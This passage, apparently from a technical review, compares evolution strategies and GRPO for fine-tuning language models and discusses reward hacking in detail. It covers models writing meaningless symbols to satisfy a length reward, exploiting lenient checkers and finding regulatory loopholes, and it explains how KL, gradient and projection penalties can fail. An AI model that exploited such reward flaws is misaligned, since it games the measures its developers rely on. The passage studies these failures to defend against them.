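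The ratio also depends on the length of the run. In Hoy and colleagues' longer runs, GRPO's drift levelled off within about 50 steps, while the ES norm kept growing with the square root of the number of updates. Some of their figures are for squared distance, which makes the contrast look larger. At step 79 in Qwen, the squared distance under ES was about 5,200 times GRPO's, so the distance was about 72 times as large. Ba and colleagues measured ratios of 41 to 44 in four models, including 41 in the same Qwen2.5 model for which Abdi and colleagues reported about 1,000. A ratio from one study therefore describes only the two training runs it compares, and it can't be used to predict how much either model will forget.

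Ba and colleagues dispute that ES causes much forgetting. They trained three models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks. In all three models, the average chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct rose under ES and fell under GRPO. This chance can rise even if a typical single answer gets worse, because it increases when answers are more varied, and ES preserves variety better. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the smallest model's single-answer accuracy fell from 27.6 per cent to 24.9 under ES and 25.0 under GRPO.

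They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set. That is possible, but Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, and their comparison with random directions suggests noise instead. Both explanations can be right. More training examples could reduce overfitting, but the formula for the drift doesn't include the number of examples.

Cognizant, whose laboratory developed the version of ES used in these experiments, gives a different account. According to *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies*, performance on earlier tasks often recovers as ES training continues, and reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. In a pure random walk, the expected distance from the base model only grows, so a recovery would mean that the damage depends on where the weights drift as well as how far. Cognizant's announcement, *LLM Fine-Tuning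 Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), describes the problem as fixed, but the company has an interest in that conclusion.

### Shorter runs and cheaper noise

Stopping early is the simplest way to limit the drift. Abdi and colleagues' model had almost reached its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. The formula puts the norm at about 50 after 200 updates and 79 after 500, so the last 300 updates added noise but almost no Countdown accuracy.

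Hoy and colleagues compared 100 updates per task with 300. When they trained the model on each of four tasks separately, the longer runs did better on every task, by 8.4 points on chemistry and by 0.9 to 3.5 points on the other three. Training on the tasks in sequence with 300 updates each sharply reduced accuracy on earlier tasks, so the researchers used 100 updates for their main results.

Even in the shorter runs, the model forgot some of what it had learned under ES. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5 per cent just after training on that task to 64.9 per cent after training on the other three, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across three runs. Under GRPO it rose slightly, from 69.2 to 70.5 per cent. In a single run with the Llama model, accuracy fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent under ES and rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent under GRPO.

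A shorter run makes the edit smaller, but a larger share of it is noise. In the model with a steady useful direction, the useful movement is αT and the noise is α√(Td/N). Dividing one by the other gives

noise / useful movement = √(d/(NT))

The step size α cancels out. NT is the total number of noisy copies the search scores, which is 3,000 in Hoy and colleagues' 100-update runs. To get the same useful movement with half the noise, the search has to score four times as many copies, either by using larger populations or by taking smaller steps over more updates.

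The other option is to reduce d, the number of dimensions the search explores. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that ES on all the weights of a large language model is ineffective and unstable because nearly all of each update is at right angles to the useful direction. It recommends searching a much smaller space that still contains directions relevant to the task. With one million adjustable numbers instead of 4 billion, and the other settings unchanged, the formula gives a drift of about 1.4 after 100 updates, close to GRPO's 1.00. This works only if the smaller space contains a good edit, and the right step size might be larger there, which would increase the drift again.

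## Does searching over weights hack rewards less than reinforcement learning over tokens?

The noise that makes evolution strategies (ES) drift may also protect them from some reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues list "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES over token-level reinforcement learning. They base this on an experiment in which GRPO sometimes trained a language model to write meaningless symbols, while ES did not.

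### The conciseness experiment

The aim was to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, give shorter answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the reply − length of a short correct answer|

with both lengths in characters. Training used only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the short answer. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with "No" as the short answer. The premises of the second question actually imply "Yes", but that reply would score one point less than any two symbols, because the reward compares only lengths. For the first question, "#" scores as well as "8".

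GRPO sampled 30 replies to each prompt, and ES scored 30 noisy copies of the model, so both methods learned from the same number of replies. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times, for 1,000 updates per run. They tried GRPO with no KL penalty and with ten values of the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1, and ES with no KL penalty at three noise scales σ. They then tested the models on eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is, sampling 20 replies to each.

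The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs. A reward of 1 means every reply had exactly the right length, and 0 means an average error of 2,000 characters. The output KL is KL(edited ‖ base).

| Search | Reward | Output KL | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
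| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

At the two lowest values of β, some GRPO runs produced short strings of symbols instead of words. A higher β prevented this, as the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty suggests. ES reached similar rewards with a lower KL and without producing nonsense, even though Hoy and colleagues found that it moves the weights much further than GRPO does.

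### What the averages leave out

Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of the averages and don't say how many there were. The two affected rows each have a standard deviation, which takes at least two runs, so one or two of the four runs at each setting must have hacked the reward. GRPO therefore had between two and four hacked runs out of eight, while ES had none out of eight. If the methods were equally prone to hacking and four of the 16 runs hacked, all four would be GRPO runs about one time in 26. If only two runs hacked, both would be GRPO runs nearly one time in four. Even if ES hacked the reward in 31 per cent of runs, all eight of its runs would still be clean about one time in 20.

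The exclusions may also explain why the KL doesn't fall as β rises. Nonsense is very unlikely under the base model, so the hacked runs probably had the highest KL, and excluding them lowers the averages at low β. The KL also varies widely between runs, with standard errors of about 0.4 and 0.6 on the averages for the two unaffected GRPO settings, so the table can't show how β affects KL.

The table includes only settings with an average reward above 0.85. Ten values of β spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale would include one at about 0.028, but the table has no row for it. That value presumably missed the cut-off even though the next values on either side met it, which suggests that luck played a large part in which GRPO settings were included.

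The evidence for lower KL under ES is stronger than the evidence for a difference in hacking. ES with σ = 0.001 had a KL 1.3 lower than GRPO with β = 0.0167, a gap of about three standard errors, though its reward was also slightly lower. At the larger noise scale, the gap was just under two standard errors. ES was also far more consistent between runs. Changing GRPO's learning rate didn't close the gap. At the two lowest rates, GRPO barely shortened the replies, whatever the β. Among the extra settings, only the highest rate with a β of 0 or 0.01 produced average rewards above 0.85, and GRPO sometimes wrote nonsense at those settings.

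None of these figures measures whether the answers are correct. A model that replied "7" to 3 + 5 would earn the full reward without writing nonsense. Qiu and colleagues use KL as a proxy for the model's abilities because it correlates strongly with question-answering performance, but a low average KL doesn't rule out wrong answers of the right length. Some replies must still have been full sentences, because a reward of 0.919 corresponds to an average error of about 160 characters.

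The bigger limitation is that the hack in this task doesn't score higher than the honest answer. "8" and "#" both get the maximum reward, so ES lost no reward by avoiding the symbols. The experiment shows which of two equally rewarded solutions each search finds, but not whether ES would avoid a hack that scores higher than honest behaviour, which is the usual danger with a flawed reward.

### The average reward of a cloud

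Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists hacks because it maximises the average reward of many noisy copies of a model, while reinforcement learning improves a single model. If small changes to a hacked model's weights usually destroy the hack, most of its noisy copies will score badly. This protects the search only if hacks are that fragile and the noise is large enough to break them.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) supports the claim about the average. A finite-difference method estimates the slope of the reward at one point by changing the weights very slightly. ES makes larger changes and keeps their size fixed, so it can't shrink the cloud to fit into a small region of high reward.

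They demonstrated the difference between ES and finite differences on invented reward functions of two weights. In one, the reward increased along a path that became steadily narrower. Finite differences followed the path to the end, but ES with σ = 0.12 stopped early because going further would have put too many of its sampled weights outside the path. ES got further with less noise. If the far end of the path were a hack, the larger noise would have kept ES from reaching it.

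In another test, the reward was a smooth hill with a small hole of zero reward at the top. ES with σ = 0.16 placed the centre of its cloud of noisy copies in the middle of the hole, because most of the copies then landed on the high ground around it. But the designer keeps the model at the centre, which scored zero. This kind of failure is specific to searches that score only the noisy copies, and scoring the centre separately would detect it. It's probably uncommon in language models, since Dailey and colleagues found that nearly all the noisy copies scored worse than the centre for most of training.

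More noise can also help a search reach a distant hack. Lehman and colleagues built a reward function that is zero between the starting point and an area of higher reward. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap because some of its copies landed on the far side, while finite differences stopped at the edge. ES could reach a flaw in the reward the same way.

The effect also appeared in a larger problem. Lehman and colleagues trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO (a policy-gradient method that limits the KL of each update). They chose ten networks from each method with similar rewards, made 1,000 noisy copies of each network, and compared the copies' median reward with the original network's. The ES networks kept significantly more of their reward than the others. TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's,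 even though TRPO adds no noise to the weights. Ordinary policy gradients can therefore also find fairly robust solutions. The study didn't test reward hacking.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the distinction between ES and following the slope at a single point disappears as the number of copies grows. Its proof shows that, with more copies, the usual ES update gets closer to one that first subtracts the centre's reward from each copy's. But the centre's reward is a baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient, and both updates use noise of the same size. Both therefore follow the gradient of the same noise-averaged reward, and the proof doesn't make ES equivalent to following that slope.

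### A narrow hack and a broad one

A reward with one weight shows when the blurring works. Suppose the reward has two bell-shaped peaks far apart, one for honest behaviour and one for a hack. A peak of height h and width s has the reward

h exp(−x²/2s²)

at a distance x from its centre. If the cloud sits exactly on the peak and has noise scale σ, its average reward is

h s / √(s² + σ²)

Let the honest peak have a height of 1 and a width of 1, and let the hack have a height of 2 and a width of 0.1. Without noise, the hack earns twice as much. The two averages are equal when

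0.2 / √(0.01 + σ²) = 1 / √(1 + σ²)

Squaring both sides and solving gives σ² = 0.03/0.96, so σ is about 0.18. With more noise than that, the honest peak has the higher average. The table's last column shows a second hack with the same height but a width of 0.6.

| Noise scale | Honest peak | Narrow hack | Broad hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.92 |
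| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

The broad hack scores higher than the honest peak at every noise scale, even though it is only 0.6 times as wide. When σ is very large, a peak's average is close to its height times its width divided by σ, so noise can put the honest peak ahead only if the hack has a smaller product of height and width. For that to happen, a hack of height 2 must be less than half as wide as the honest peak.

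In a real model, a hack can be fragile in many directions at once, in which case much less noise is enough to reverse the order of the peaks. If the peaks had these widths in each of 100 independent directions, the order would reverse at a noise scale of about 0.012 instead of 0.18. This makes it more plausible that the small σ in Qiu and colleagues' experiments had an effect. But if the hack is fragile in only one direction and as wide as the honest peak in the other 99, the threshold stays at 0.18.

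These averages show which peak ES would favour if it could compare them. But the search climbs from the base model, so it can end on the honest peak just because that peak is nearer.

### Are hacks usually narrow?

Some evidence for narrow hacks comes from token-level reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar replies, two nearly identical replies deserve similar scores. A proxy reward that scores them very differently must therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

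Ackermann and colleagues penalise the squared norm of the policy gradient to steer training towards flatter regions. In one experiment, they trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on grade-school mathematics, using scores from a larger model that had access to the correct answers. The gradient norm rose just as the trained model began to exploit the larger model's scoring, and its true accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen with the gradient penalty. They also report better results with their method than with a KL penalty across several tasks.

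A sharp peak is a sign that the proxy reward is wrong, but the proxy can also be wrong in a flat region. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to longer replies, the error creates no sharp peak, and a model can exploit it by making all its replies a little longer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their penalty keeps a model out of flat but incorrect regions. Their theory also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

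There is no general reason for a hack to be more fragile than honest behaviour. Whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted, and neither the reward nor the weights contain that information. Gan and Isola's format corrections, for example, satisfy the measure and are robust. They came from a vote among copies of a model, each with random noise added to all its weights, so many different disturbances must have produced them. A wide cloud of perturbed weights wouldn't prevent a change that random noise produces so often.

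Destructive edits can be more robust still. A digit classifier that always answers "3" because the score for "3" is enormous will go on answering "3" after almost any small disturbance. A classifier that recognises nine digits and ignores the tenth has much more to lose. Suppose an ES search used Malik's reward with α = 1 and β = −2, where the MaskWorld edit earns 0.94 and the constant answer earns 0.11. Suppose also that each noisy copy of the edited network either works as well as the original or guesses at random, which earns −0.1. If a share p of the copies still work, the average reward of the cloud around the edited network is

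0.94p − 0.1(1 − p)

This falls below 0.11 when p is less than about 0.2. If noise breaks more than about four-fifths of the copies, ES would favour the wrecked network, even though the targeted edit gets more than eight times as much reward without noise. In this case, averaging over noisy copies causes the destructive solution instead of preventing it.

### Sampling words instead of weights

Qiu and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the width of the hack. Reinforcement learning samples every token at random, so it has many chances to draw a single token that hacks the reward. Their ES copies always write the most probable next token, so an unlikely token appears only if the noise makes it the most probable one.

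The difference could be large in the conciseness task. If each GRPO update used both prompts, a run sampled 60,000 replies. Suppose the base model replies with a single symbol once in 10,000 attempts. GRPO would then sample about six such replies even if training never made them more common. If the other 29 replies in the group were equally long, rescaling the rewards would give the single-symbol reply a weight of 5.4 and each of the others about −0.2. Even one such reply could make the symbol noticeably more likely next time.

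To produce the same reply, an ES copy has to make the symbol more probable than every other first token. If the usual first token has a probability of 0.5, the noise must change the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of more than 5,000. A change that large would probably spoil many other replies too. ES might therefore have avoided the nonsense because its copies never wrote it, rather than because the noisy copies around a hacked model scored badly.

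If sampling is the main reason for ES's advantage, that advantage could disappear when the copies draw their replies at random, or when the hack is already among the model's most probable replies. If the cloud is the main reason, the advantage should shrink as σ gets smaller, even if the way of choosing words stays the same. The published runs can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither ES setting in the table produced any hacks.

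Qiu and colleagues call the smoothing effect a plausible hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. When they presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they had added results on mathematics and puzzles. In their slides, they still claimed less reward hacking, but the evidence for that claim continued to come from the conciseness task.

Later comparisons of ES and GRPO have mostly measured accuracy, variety and forgetting, but the reward in one of them has a small loophole that could serve as a further test. Ba and colleagues gave ES a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required format, and 0 for an answer in any other format. A model that learns only the format therefore gets 0.1 on every problem without solving any, which is more than the average of 0.08 for a model that solves 8 per cent of the problems and gets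 the format wrong on the rest. Counting wrong but well-formatted answers during training, under both ES and GRPO, would show whether models trained with either method learn the format before they learn to solve the problems.

A more direct test would add noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of the GRPO models that learned to write symbols, then measure the reward again to see how fragile the hack is. Models that give short correct answers could be tested the same way for comparison. If the symbols still earn a high reward under the noise, averaging the reward over the cloud of perturbed weights can't be the reason ES avoided them.

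## When do these penalties fail?

A penalty for moving away from the base model works well when a hack earns only slightly more than a sensible reply and the base model almost never produces it, as with the nonsense reply in the earlier KL calculations. The penalty can fail if the reward contains enormous errors or if the base model already produces the hack fairly often, and some penalties only delay a hack. The training experiments on these failures all use reinforcement learning over tokens.

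### Enormous errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as a reply's true quality plus an error. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The paper's main result is that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any chosen average reward, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small output KL. If the extreme rewards come from errors, this policy's replies are no better than the base model's.

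The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of replies that score above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these replies scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward.

For example, suppose the base model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Its average reward is then 1.5, and replies that score above t average 1.5t. The table shows what happens with c = 10.

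| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base model | Chance, new policy | Average reward | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.00029 |

The KL is roughly the new chance of a reward above t times the log of the ratio of the new chance to the old one. From each row to the next, the new chance falls tenfold but the log grows by only 4.6, so the KL shrinks. If the new chance is 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, the average reward grows without limit as t increases, and the KL still goes to 0. Exponential tails don't allow the average to rise this way while the KL goes to 0. If the chance of a reward above x were e⁻ˣ, raising the average by the same 15 points would take a KL of at least 12.2.

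For language models, the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does. It proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed rewards, the normalising constant Z of the KL-regularised optimum is infinite for every β, so training has no optimum to approach. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL, in which case true quality might rise too. A search would also find a one-in-a-billion reply only by luck.

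The result doesn't apply to bounded rewards. If every reply earns between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL of K can raise the average reward by at most √(K/2), which is 0.012 at the KL in the table's last row. The bound has to apply to each reply. Squashing only the average reward makes the problem worse, because once the average is near its ceiling, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the KL. Clipping can also distort a reward whose extreme values reflect real outcomes. For example, clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards would give it the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

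Light tails alone don't make a reward safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality at the KL-regularised optimum rises without limit as β falls if quality has no upper bound, quality and error both have light tails, and the two are independent. Independence matters because exp((quality + error)/β) then splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, so a lower β favours better replies whatever the errors do.

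They also give an example without independence, in which the search simply keeps replies above a threshold. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Replies with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other replies have no error. At every level of quality, the errors average 0. Yet among replies with a proxy reward above 6, those that got there through a large error outnumber the truly excellent ones by more than a million to one. As the threshold rises, average quality levels off at 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores come mostly from replies near the top of the range with errors.)

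They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, by scoring random token sequences and, for the larger model, text from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random sequences. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring text. A policy that wrote the best result 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of about 13.4, but its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Sampling 600,000 replies from the base model and keeping the best one has about the same KL and raises the reward far more. So the theorem describes a real weakness of KL penalties, but neither reward model seems to expose it.

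### A hack that the base model already produces

At the KL-regularised optimum, two replies with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the base model. A pass-or-fail checker that accepts a wrong answer rewards it as much as the right one, so changing β doesn't change their relative odds. The table shows the optimum for a base model that gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.

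| β | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| 0.3 | 77.2% | 19.3% | 3.4% |
| Close to 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In every row, one in five accepted answers is wrong. The penalty stops the wrong answer from gaining on the right one, but it also prevents the reverse.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how far actual training departs from this optimum. They used a network with 101,706 weights and 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The only possible replies are the 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate every probability exactly instead of sampling. For each question, the checker accepts the right answer and one planted wrong answer. The base model is right 44 per cent of the time. Its hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averages 0.128 across the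 questions.

When each question had a different planted answer, training without a KL penalty mostly removed the hack. The hack fraction fell by 0.104, and accuracy reached 0.978. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 brought the hack fraction back to its original level and cut accuracy to 0.821. At that hack fraction, accuracy can't exceed about 87 per cent, even if the checker accepts every answer. Answers that the checker rejects account for the remaining gap of about five percentage points, and the penalty preserves those too.

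Training could remove the hack because all the questions share the same weights. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p on every question, and the checker accepts a share V of all the model's replies. A question that accepts the wrong answer pushes it up in proportion to p(1 − V), and one that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to pV. If a share u of the questions accept it, the net push is proportional to

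p(u − V)

At V = 0.5, an answer accepted for one question in 64 gets a push of −0.48p, and an answer accepted for all of them gets +0.5p. This simple formula predicted the direction of the effect for only 53 per cent of individual questions, so it is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting results.

The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the hack fraction after training averaged 0.160 over ten runs, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. When each question had its own wrong answer, the average was 0.025. At three times the learning rate, the shared hack grew in every run, by 0.60 on average, and GRPO produced a similar rise. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

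A KL penalty should therefore help when the same wrong answer works on most questions and training amplifies it. The experiment doesn't give a general rule for telling the cases apart, because at the two highest learning rates training also amplified hacks that worked on only one question. The network is also tiny, and its hacks came from examples in its supervised training, not from its own exploration.

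Repairing the checker may be a better use of effort than tuning β. Li, Pandey and Chen made a checker accept one wrong answer on every question and a separate wrong answer for each question, then removed one kind or the other. Each repair eliminated 64 errors. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the shared answer and 0.909 after removing the separate ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The checker's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in all these runs, so it did not reveal the loss of accuracy.

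### A penalty that only delays the hack

A designer can also penalise the bad outcomes a hack might cause. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tried this in simulations of real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed. A language model with 30 billion weights proposes a plan, and a second model works out the plan's consequences and scores them using a published list of gains and deductions. In a social-media simulation, for instance, reaching an audience earns 20 points and a suspended account loses 100. Each loophole the first model finds becomes a new rule in the next prompt. The main measure, recall, is the share of real amendments that match a loophole the model found.

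In 32 of these simulations, reinforcement learning reached a recall of 61 per cent. Liu and colleagues then multiplied only the deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Larger factors delayed the first loophole, but recall stayed largely flat. The deductions penalized consequences in the simulation, not distance from the base model as KL and norm penalties do.

A likely reason is that a good loophole follows the rules as written and so triggers few deductions. Suppose one plan gains 500 points with a 10 per cent risk of losing 100, and another gains 400 with no risk. Multiplying the deduction by 20 lowers the first plan's expected score from 490 to 300. The second plan is then better, but it may be a loophole too. The training reward also depends on how plans rank against each other, so a larger deduction has no effect unless it changes the ranking or stops a plan from beating the previous best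 score.

A separate test of KL penalties covered only three of the simulations. Average recall was 0.70 without a penalty and either 0.67 or 0.73 with β between 0.001 and 0.5, with no trend. The individual scores are all multiples of 0.1, which would fit ten amendments per simulation. In that case, the penalty changed the total by one amendment out of 30. Sampling less varied plans was the strongest defence, lowering recall to 0.57.

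This is weak evidence that KL penalties only delay hacks. Training lasted ten iterations, so the model may not have moved far enough for a penalty to matter. The base model could also find many of the loopholes. With the same number of samples and no training, it found 54 per cent of the amendments across the 32 simulations. A penalty that keeps a model close to the base model can't be expected to remove those loopholes. Recall also counts each loophole once, however often the model uses it, so it would not show that a penalty had made hacks rarer.

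### Looking for flat regions

Unlike a norm penalty on the edit, the gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues lets the model move any distance from the base model, as long as the squared norm of the policy gradient stays small. Each update has three steps:

- Sample replies and compute the gradient g of the loss, which is the negative of the average reward.
- Shift the weights temporarily to w + εg, where ε is small, and compute the gradient g′ there using the same replies.
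- Return to w and update the weights:

w ← w − η[ g + (γ/2)(g′ − g)/ε ]

Here η is the learning rate and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction (g′ − g)/ε approximates half the derivative of the squared gradient norm. For example, with a single weight, g = 2 and ε = 0.01, the temporary shift is 0.02. If the slope there is 1.8, the fraction is −20, and with γ = 0.02 the step is proportional to 1.8 instead of 2. The shift goes uphill in loss, while training goes downhill, so a gentler slope at the shifted point suggests a steeper one in the direction of training, and the method takes a smaller step. The second gradient adds little to the total training time. In one experiment, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

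The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer and its format or from a language model that judged the answer. The columns give the size of the trained model in billions of weights.

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
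| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the judge's scores kept rising while the larger model became nearly useless at mathematics. The smaller model's hacked replies contained extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy when the program checked its answers. The gradient penalty did best in all four columns, though only the smaller model has repeated runs.

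It also did best in training from preferences. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred its replies to reference replies 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent under a KL penalty. The same judge had supplied the training preferences, so this test is less independent than the mathematics one.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. Each replacement multiplies the old optimum by another factor of exp(R/β), so the optimal policy after i rounds is the same as with a penalty of β/i and the original reference. In practice, no fixed β matched the results of this method on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-weight model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to training long enough in each round to settle in a flat region. Two searches with the same theoretical optimum can therefore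 reach different policies.

The main danger is a hack that is itself flat, and one later experiment may be an example. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts. With the loophole removed, the model trained with a gradient penalty earned 0.39 after one pass through the data, and the model trained without the penalty earned 0.19. After two passes, both earned 0. A model might keep exploiting a shortcut in the prompt after many small changes to its weights, which would make the hack flat, but Deng and colleagues didn't measure this. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of their penalty for each model, so better tuning might have delayed the collapse further.

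### Keeping only trusted directions

Deng and colleagues propose restricting the direction of each update instead. They first train the model for a few steps on clean examples with ordinary supervised learning and record how each weight matrix changes. From the singular value decomposition of this change, they keep the output directions of the K strongest components as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

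G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ is a diagonal matrix containing each direction's share of the total strength. Suppose K = 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1. A gradient with a component of 4 along each trusted direction and 4 along some other direction keeps 3 along the first, 1 along the second and nothing along the other.

The idea came from comparing two runs. In the run without hacking, the strongest direction of change at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the one at step 80. In the run with hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. This is only a correlation, and the model may have changed direction because it was learning the hack.

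The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is another method that looks for flat regions.

| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
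| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All six runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.001, so the projection was added to a KL penalty rather than replacing it. That penalty imposes almost no restraint, because at the optimum a reply that earns 1 more reward can overtake one that is up to e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under the reference policy. The experiment therefore doesn't compare projection with a strong KL penalty.

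Projection may also only delay the hack. The model avoided it for about 200 updates with K = 5 and K = 10, and for at least 400 with K = 1. If the reported batch size counts replies, one pass through the data takes about 95 updates, so the table stops just before the larger values of K begin to fail.

Projection removes most of the gradient, so smaller steps could explain some of the delay. The high peak rewards suggest that slow learning isn't the whole explanation, but the clean examples may also have contributed to those rewards. Many optimisers, including Adam, rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can take the final update outside the trusted directions. The method also can't block a hack that lies within those directions. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

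### Searches that propose edits

The heavy-tail theorem is about distributions of rewards, so it also applies to a distribution over edits, with the search KL in place of the output KL. Evolution strategies with fixed noise can't use the proof's construction, because their bell curve can only move as a whole and can't shift one sample in 100,000 onto a few extreme edits. Most rewards in these searches are also bounded (Malik's lies between −2 and 3), though He and colleagues' pruning reward would be infinite for an empty network. GRPO and evolution strategies also rescale rewards, which limits the influence of a single extreme score, however large.

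The argument about equal rewards also applies to a search KL penalty. Suppressing the digit 7 and removing it earn the same reward, so a search at its optimum would keep their starting ratio. A higher reward can overcome a bad starting ratio only if β is low enough. In the earlier invented example with α = 1, wrecking edits were 100 times as common as targeted ones and earned 0.83 less. Targeted edits become more common than wrecking edits at the optimum only when β is below 0.83/log 100, or about 0.18.

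Li, Pandey and Chen's mechanism should also appear in these searches, because a single edit affects the answers to every question, but its strength may differ. In Qiu and colleagues' version of evolution strategies, each copy writes only its most probable answer, so a low-probability hack has no effect on the score. Larger deductions have the same problem in any type of search, because an edit that suppresses the digit 7 without harming the other nine digits avoids any deduction for lost accuracy, however large.

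The gradient penalty is harder to transfer. An evolution strategy would have to subtract two noisy gradient estimates and divide the result by a small number, which magnifies the noise. It also averages over noisy copies, which already favours flat regions to some extent. In a search like Malik's, the penalty would make the reward less sensitive to changes in the agent's weights, but wouldn't necessarily make the edited network robust.

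Projection is simpler to adapt, because the search can restrict its noise or edits to the trusted directions. With five output directions in a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an evolution strategy would search 5,000 dimensions instead of a million, and its random drift would be about 14 times shorter. The designer would still need clean examples of the wanted change. Gao, Unal and colleagues found that brief training on randomly labelled examples, a natural choice for the digit 7, mostly suppresses a class without removing it. Directions learned that way would lead the search towards suppression.
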